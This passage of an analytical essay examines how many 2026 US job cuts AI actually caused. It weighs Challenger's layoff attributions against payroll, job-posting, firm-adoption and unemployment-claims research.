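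Challenger is most likely to miss job cuts that happen because customers leave for an AI product. AI could also reduce a company's sales more indirectly, when workers replaced at other companies have less to spend. In a model by Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas, a company that replaces a worker keeps the whole saving, while all the companies in the industry share the resulting loss of sales. In their example, AI costs 30% of the wage, displaced workers recover 30% of their lost income, and workers spend half of their income in the industry. Replacing a worker paid $100,000 would save the company $70,000 and reduce the industry's sales by $35,000. If the industry had ten equal companies, the other nine would together lose $31,500 of those sales.

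In the model, those nine companies only earn less, but real companies might respond to lower earnings by cutting staff. They would sincerely blame weak demand, and Challenger would record the cuts under an economic reason even though AI had caused them. The model is theoretical and uses assumed numbers, so it explains how such cuts could happen but is not evidence that they have.

### A worked example with the 2026 figures

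From January to November 2026, employers announced 692,510 job cuts, and Challenger recorded 142,393 of them under AI and 550,117 under other reasons. Let *p* be the share of the AI-labelled cuts that AI really caused, and *q* the share of the others that it caused. Then:

Announced cuts caused by AI = 142,393*p* + 550,117*q*

Over-attribution makes *p* less than 1, and under-attribution makes *q* more than 0. Here are the results for two illustrative values of each:

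| | *q* = 0.05 | *q* = 0.15 |
|---|---|---|
| *p* = 0.5 | 98,700 | 153,700 |
| *p* = 0.9 | 155,700 | 210,700 |

These shares are hypothetical, and nobody has measured either one. The example shows how much the total depends on the cuts that employers did not blame on AI. Raising *q* by one percentage point adds about 5,500 jobs, while raising *p* by one point adds about 1,400. If half of the AI labels were wrong, Challenger's count would still be too low if AI had caused more than 13% of the other cuts. If a tenth of the labels were wrong, that threshold would fall to 2.6%.

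This is awkward because the public argument is mostly about *p*, which is also the easier of the two to investigate.

AI clearly didn't cause some of the other cuts, including 23,794 in government and about 30,000 at UPS, which linked its cuts to a plan to deliver fewer parcels for Amazon. If AI caused none of those, it would have to have caused about 17% of the rest for *q* to reach 0.15. That seems high but not absurd, since the largest of the other reasons is market and economic conditions, which might include many cuts caused by AI competitors. Lichtenberg gives 130,531 cuts for that reason, apparently through the end of October, by which time it had overtaken AI as the year's leading reason.

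The value of *p* also depends on what "because of AI" means. Suppose AI already did the work in 20% of the labelled cuts, employers expected it to do so later in 30%, they put the saved salaries toward AI spending in another 30%, and AI was only an excuse in the last 20%. By the counterfactual test, *p* would be 0.8, or about 113,900 jobs. Someone who accepted the same breakdown but counted only work that AI had already taken over would set *p* at 0.2 and get about 28,500 jobs, a quarter as many.

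The formula leaves out cuts that employers never announced, however large *p* and *q* are, and jobs that they never created or didn't refill. Some of the 692,510 announced cuts are abroad, some are years away, and some may never happen. The result is therefore a number of announced cuts, not of people in the United States who lost their jobs.

### Gross and net losses

Gross job losses are all the jobs that disappear because of AI. Net losses are gross losses minus the jobs that AI creates. If AI leads one company to dismiss 100 support agents and another to hire 60 electricians for a data centre, the gross loss is 100 and the net loss is 40. The agents probably won't become electricians, so many people can face hardship even when the net loss is small.

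Challenger counts job cuts attributed to AI but not jobs that AI creates. Lichtenberg reports that Goldman Sachs economists, who looked at both, counted 208,000 corporate layoffs attributed to AI from May 2023 through October 2026, about 8% more than the 193,226 Challenger had recorded by then. They also estimated that construction jobs exposed to data centres had risen by 319,000 since 2022, relative to the general trend in construction.

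The difference between the two numbers, 111,000, does not measure how many jobs AI has added. The 208,000 leaves out hiring freezes and teams that shrink as people leave. The 319,000 is an estimate of growth above a trend, not a headcount, and the work ends when the buildings are finished. The difference also leaves out every other kind of job that AI has created or destroyed.

Goldman's model estimated that AI was causing a net loss of about 11,000 jobs a month in AI-affected industries as of June 2026. Challenger recorded an average of about 12,900 AI-attributed cuts a month in 2026. The similarity between the two figures probably means little, because they measure such different things.

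### How employment falls without layoffs

Companies lose some employees every year and have to hire to stay the same size. Suppose 12 of a bank's 80 junior analysts leave in a year. If the bank hires only four replacements because AI now prepares the first drafts of reports, it ends the year with 72 analysts. Neither Challenger nor the state counts the eight lost jobs, because the bank dismissed nobody and announced nothing. The eight people who would have got those jobs lose out, probably without knowing it.

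*Displacement Is Endogenous* (2026) uses a simulated labor market to separate jobs lost through dismissals from openings that go to AI instead of people. Companies start with 250 positions and can fill openings with AI workers at 70% of the human wage. AI's arrival left 12.2 fewer people employed on average. The loss was 5.0 when the simulation ruled out dismissals, because AI workers still filled openings that people would otherwise have filled. Allowing dismissals accounted for the other 7.2.

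Companies in the simulation dismissed about 22 people per run, nearly twice the fall in human employment, because most of those dismissed found new jobs. Some of those jobs would otherwise have gone to other applicants. So even a perfect count of layoffs would have been a poor measure of the fall in employment. In the simulation, 41% of the loss occurred without dismissals, but that share depends on the assumed costs and can't be applied to the United States.

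### Young workers in AI-exposed jobs

The best-known evidence of reduced hiring comes from *Canaries in the Coal Mine* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026), which uses records from the payroll company ADP. Its main sample follows the same firms from January 2021 through June 2026 and covers 3.5 to 5 million employees each month. The paper sorts occupations into five equal groups by how many of their tasks a language model could help with or do, then compares employment by age.

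The sample shows no sign of widespread job losses. Total employment in it grew by about 6% from November 2022, when ChatGPT came out, to June 2026. Employment in the group of occupations most exposed to AI grew by about 4%.

Among workers aged 22 to 25, employment has fallen by about 11% since 2022 in the two groups of jobs most exposed to AI and grown by about 10% in the other three. Employment in the exposed jobs is therefore 19% lower than if it had kept pace with the others. This gap was 15% in July 2025. Older workers show no comparable gap.

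The gap comes from hiring rather than dismissals. Young workers became less likely to leave their jobs, and the drop was at least as large in the occupations most exposed to AI as in the least exposed. Widespread AI layoffs would have made departures from the most exposed occupations more common.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues also examined data on how people use Anthropic's Claude models. Young workers' employment fell most in occupations where people mainly had the AI do tasks for them, and did not fall in the same way where people mainly used it to help with their own work. This is some of the better evidence that AI is involved, because a general slump in office hiring wouldn't obviously hit the first group of occupations harder than the second.

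The researchers say plainly that they haven't shown that AI caused the gap, and there are good reasons for caution:

- **Education.** Exposed jobs tend to be graduate jobs. Comparing occupations with similar shares of graduates cuts the gap between the most and least exposed groups from 18% to 9%. In a second sample it falls from 19% to 6%, which could be chance.
- **Earlier trends.** Exposed occupations boomed during the pandemic and were already losing ground before ChatGPT. Their position relative to the least exposed has fallen by about 30 percentage points since mid-2020, and about 13 of those points only undid the boom.
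- **National data.** A large government survey shows a gap of just 2.2% between 2022 and 2024, with a margin of error that includes zero. The ADP sample shows 13.2% for the same period.

The education result is hard to interpret. Adjusting for education removes part of AI's own effect if AI is best at what people learn from textbooks, but it accounts for a real alternative explanation if the pandemic damaged students' skills. The authors treat the two estimates as the ends of a range, which seems right.

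Higher interest rates probably don't explain most of the 18% gap. The gap barely changes after adjusting for how sensitive each occupation is to interest rates, and it kept widening after rates peaked.

*The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates* (Fairlie and Wu, 2026) found no jump in recent graduates' unemployment in summer 2026 compared with earlier summers, and no significant rise relative to older graduates or young people without degrees. It used the government's monthly household survey for June, July and August. Fairlie and Wu expected that summer to be a good time to look for an effect, because graduates enter the job market then and workplaces were using AI widely by 2026. Including people who wanted a job but weren't counted as unemployed made the rate nearly two percentage points higher, but this broader rate showed no significant increase either.

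Both studies could be right. A graduate who would have become a junior programmer may take a job in a shop instead, which reduces employment in exposed occupations without adding to unemployment. The household survey is also small once researchers divide it by age and occupation, so it could miss a moderate effect. But if AI had kept a large share of graduates from finding any work, Fairlie and Wu should have seen it.

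Older workers may suffer more when they do lose a job. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Goldman says AI layoffs are starting to leave a 'long-lasting' scar*, reports that AI layoffs were hurting workers aged 35 and over the most, and that their search for a new job took about five weeks longer. This doesn't contradict the payroll study, because it concerns what happens to people after a layoff, not how many people employers lay off.

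### The economy as a whole

Researchers who look for AI's effect across all occupations mostly don't find one. The Budget Lab at Yale tracks whether the mix of occupations has changed unusually since ChatGPT came out. Brookings' *New data show no AI jobs apocalypse for now* explains that if AI were automating jobs at scale, fewer people should be working in the occupations most at risk. The first analysis covered 33 months and found a broadly stable labor market.

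In its October 14, 2026 update, the lab found no connection between its measures of AI use and either employment or unemployment, according to EconoTimes' *Economists Test AI as Effects on Research Jobs Remain Unclear* (2026). Changes in the mix of occupations hadn't clearly followed AI's arrival either.

Lightcast, which collects job postings, takes a similar view. Its economist Elena Magrini told *Human Resources Director* in October that despite narratives of AI replacing workers en masse, "we are not seeing that in the labor data". She gave no figures.

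In *AI Adoption and Firms' Job-Posting Behavior*, Liu and Webber (2026) combined Lightcast's job postings with the Census Bureau's survey of AI use and found no reduction in postings at firms or in industries that use more AI. They concluded that AI hadn't caused even a modest part of the national slowdown in postings since the pandemic recovery. But they looked at total postings, so a company that advertised fewer junior coding jobs and more sales jobs could show no change.

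Goldman Sachs partly disagrees. It finds that industries with higher AI adoption have had weaker payroll growth outside manufacturing and higher unemployment, and calls the relationship statistically significant. This is a correlation, and those industries may have differed in other ways. Goldman also sees losses in marketing, graphic design, customer service and some technology jobs.

*Execution and Evaluation* (2026) shows why such correlations are hard to interpret. Among 364 occupations that mainly involve thinking, employment in those where AI could do much of the work and was heavily used fell by 11.5% from 2022 to 2025, relative to those where neither was true. The paper doesn't attribute this decline to AI adoption. A team that has lost staff may turn to AI to cope, and weak demand could lead a company both to cut jobs and to look for cheaper ways of working.

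The cuts attributed to AI are too few to show up in national figures, so these results are little help in judging whether employers described their layoffs correctly.

### Companies that adopt AI

Comparing companies that use AI with companies that don't comes closer to showing what employment would have been without AI, but the two groups already differed before adoption. *AI Adoption in S&P 500 Firms* (2026) found no large-scale fall in headcount at big American companies through 2025. It also found that the technology companies that had adopted the most AI employed more people on average, but this is mostly because larger technology companies adopt more AI, so it isn't evidence that AI adds jobs.

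Raymond and Dillon (2026) found a way around this problem in *AI-Assisted Programming and Labor Demand*. They studied 5,414 multinational firms that used GitHub, a service for storing and managing code, before it launched its AI coding assistant, Copilot, for businesses in January 2023. Each firm reviewed its GitHub contract on a schedule set before Copilot existed. Buying Copilot was easier during a review because the lawyers, security staff and budget managers were already meeting, so some firms adopted it earlier than others just because their reviews came sooner.

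A year after a review, firms were 20 percentage points more likely to have adopted Copilot than firms still waiting for one. Among firms that adopted because of the review, hiring of technical workers fell by 29%, from about 55 people a quarter to 39. Their hiring of junior software engineers fell by about 40%, while their hiring of experienced engineers didn't change.

Raymond and Dillon found no meaningful change in the number of people leaving or in the total number of technical workers over the first year. The firms had 8,000 employees on average, so 16 fewer hires a quarter is about 0.2% of the workforce.

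This is probably the strongest causal evidence in these studies. The firms' hiring didn't differ by review date before Copilot came out, and hiring of accountants and other non-technical professionals didn't change afterwards. Dillon works for Microsoft, which owns GitHub. The result on layoffs is convenient for Microsoft, unlike the result on junior hiring.

The study's main weakness is that its data end in June 2025. During the years it covers, Copilot mostly suggested code and answered questions, while the companies that cited AI in the spring of 2026 had much more capable tools. The study also counts dismissals and resignations together, so a fall in resignations could have hidden a rise in layoffs.

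*AI Adoption and Firm Size* (Bonin, Darougheh and Kuchler, 2026) found a similar pattern in Denmark. It matched an official survey of firms' AI use to records of every wage payment in the country. It then measured how far employment at firms that began using AI in 2023 departed from its earlier path, and compared this with the same measure for firms that hadn't adopted AI. Employment at the adopters fell 6% behind after two years and 11% behind by late 2025. The shortfall again came from less hiring, not more layoffs, and was much larger in AI-exposed occupations (25%) than in others (7%).

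The whole effect came from firms with fewer than 100 full-time workers, which together employ too few people to change national employment. Denmark's AI-exposed industries lost jobs, but Bonin and colleagues attribute only about a quarter of that loss to AI adoption.

It isn't clear why large Danish firms show no effect when Raymond and Dillon found one at multinationals with thousands of employees. The American-led study looked at hiring of technical workers and the Danish one at total employment, so a small change in a large firm would be visible only in the hiring data. 中财网 mentions research that instead found large companies cut relatively more jobs after adopting AI.

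### Do the timing and industries match Challenger's?

The timing of the AI-attributed cuts in Challenger's reports mostly doesn't match the payroll data. Young workers in jobs exposed to AI were already 15% behind by July 2025, although Challenger had attributed almost no cuts to AI in the first half of that year. The gap then widened steadily. Challenger's AI count swings with a few large announcements, but the payroll data show no similar swings, and changes in hiring build up slowly across thousands of firms.

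Raymond and Dillon's result fits the early part of the Challenger series, since both show very few AI layoffs before July 2025. But neither can confirm the other, because employers may not have been citing AI as a reason for layoffs then.

California's unemployment claims offer the closest comparison, because most people who file them have recently lost a job. Hyman, von Wachter and colleagues (2026) sort these claims by how exposed the claimant's occupation is to AI in *California AI-Unemployment Tracker (CAIT)*. They found no statewide surge in claims through May 2026, and exposed workers' share hadn't risen significantly from before the pandemic.

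But claims rose among college-educated workers in exposed occupations after ChatGPT came out, and they stayed high. Exposed workers in the San Francisco Bay Area had a sharp and lasting increase, and claims were also particularly high in information and professional services. Readers of the Challenger report would expect AI layoffs in that region and those industries, since technology companies have announced the most cuts and California accounts for 20% of all cuts announced in 2026.

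The match supports AI as a cause of the increase in unemployment claims but doesn't prove it. Technology companies also hired too many people during the pandemic, and laying them off would raise claims among the same workers in the same places. The increase began well before large numbers of employers were citing AI.

By September 2026 the three-month average of claims from highly exposed occupations had fallen from about 52,200 to 49,900, or from 71,800 to 65,300 on Hyman and colleagues' other measure of exposure. Challenger's AI count was also falling that summer, which weakly suggests that the two series agree on timing. However, the claims include everyone in exposed occupations, whatever the reason they lost their jobs. California alone has roughly four times as many of these claims a month as the whole country has AI-attributed cuts, so the Challenger cuts could explain only a small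 part of any change in claims.

Outside California, the industries that announced AI-attributed cuts match less closely with those where studies find a possible AI effect. Leaving out technology firms barely changes the payroll gap for young workers, so if AI is causing the gap, its effect on hiring extends well beyond the industry that announced most of the AI-attributed cuts through the summer. The Danish effect is limited to small firms, which rarely appear in Challenger's count.

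November's cuts only partly fit the studies. Allstate's office jobs are the kind that researchers rate as highly exposed to language models. Procter & Gamble's product-supply jobs, many of them in factories and warehouses, mostly are not, yet they probably make up at least half of that month's AI total. Either robots and other automation account for much of Procter & Gamble's plan, or AI will next affect occupations other than the ones the studies focus on.
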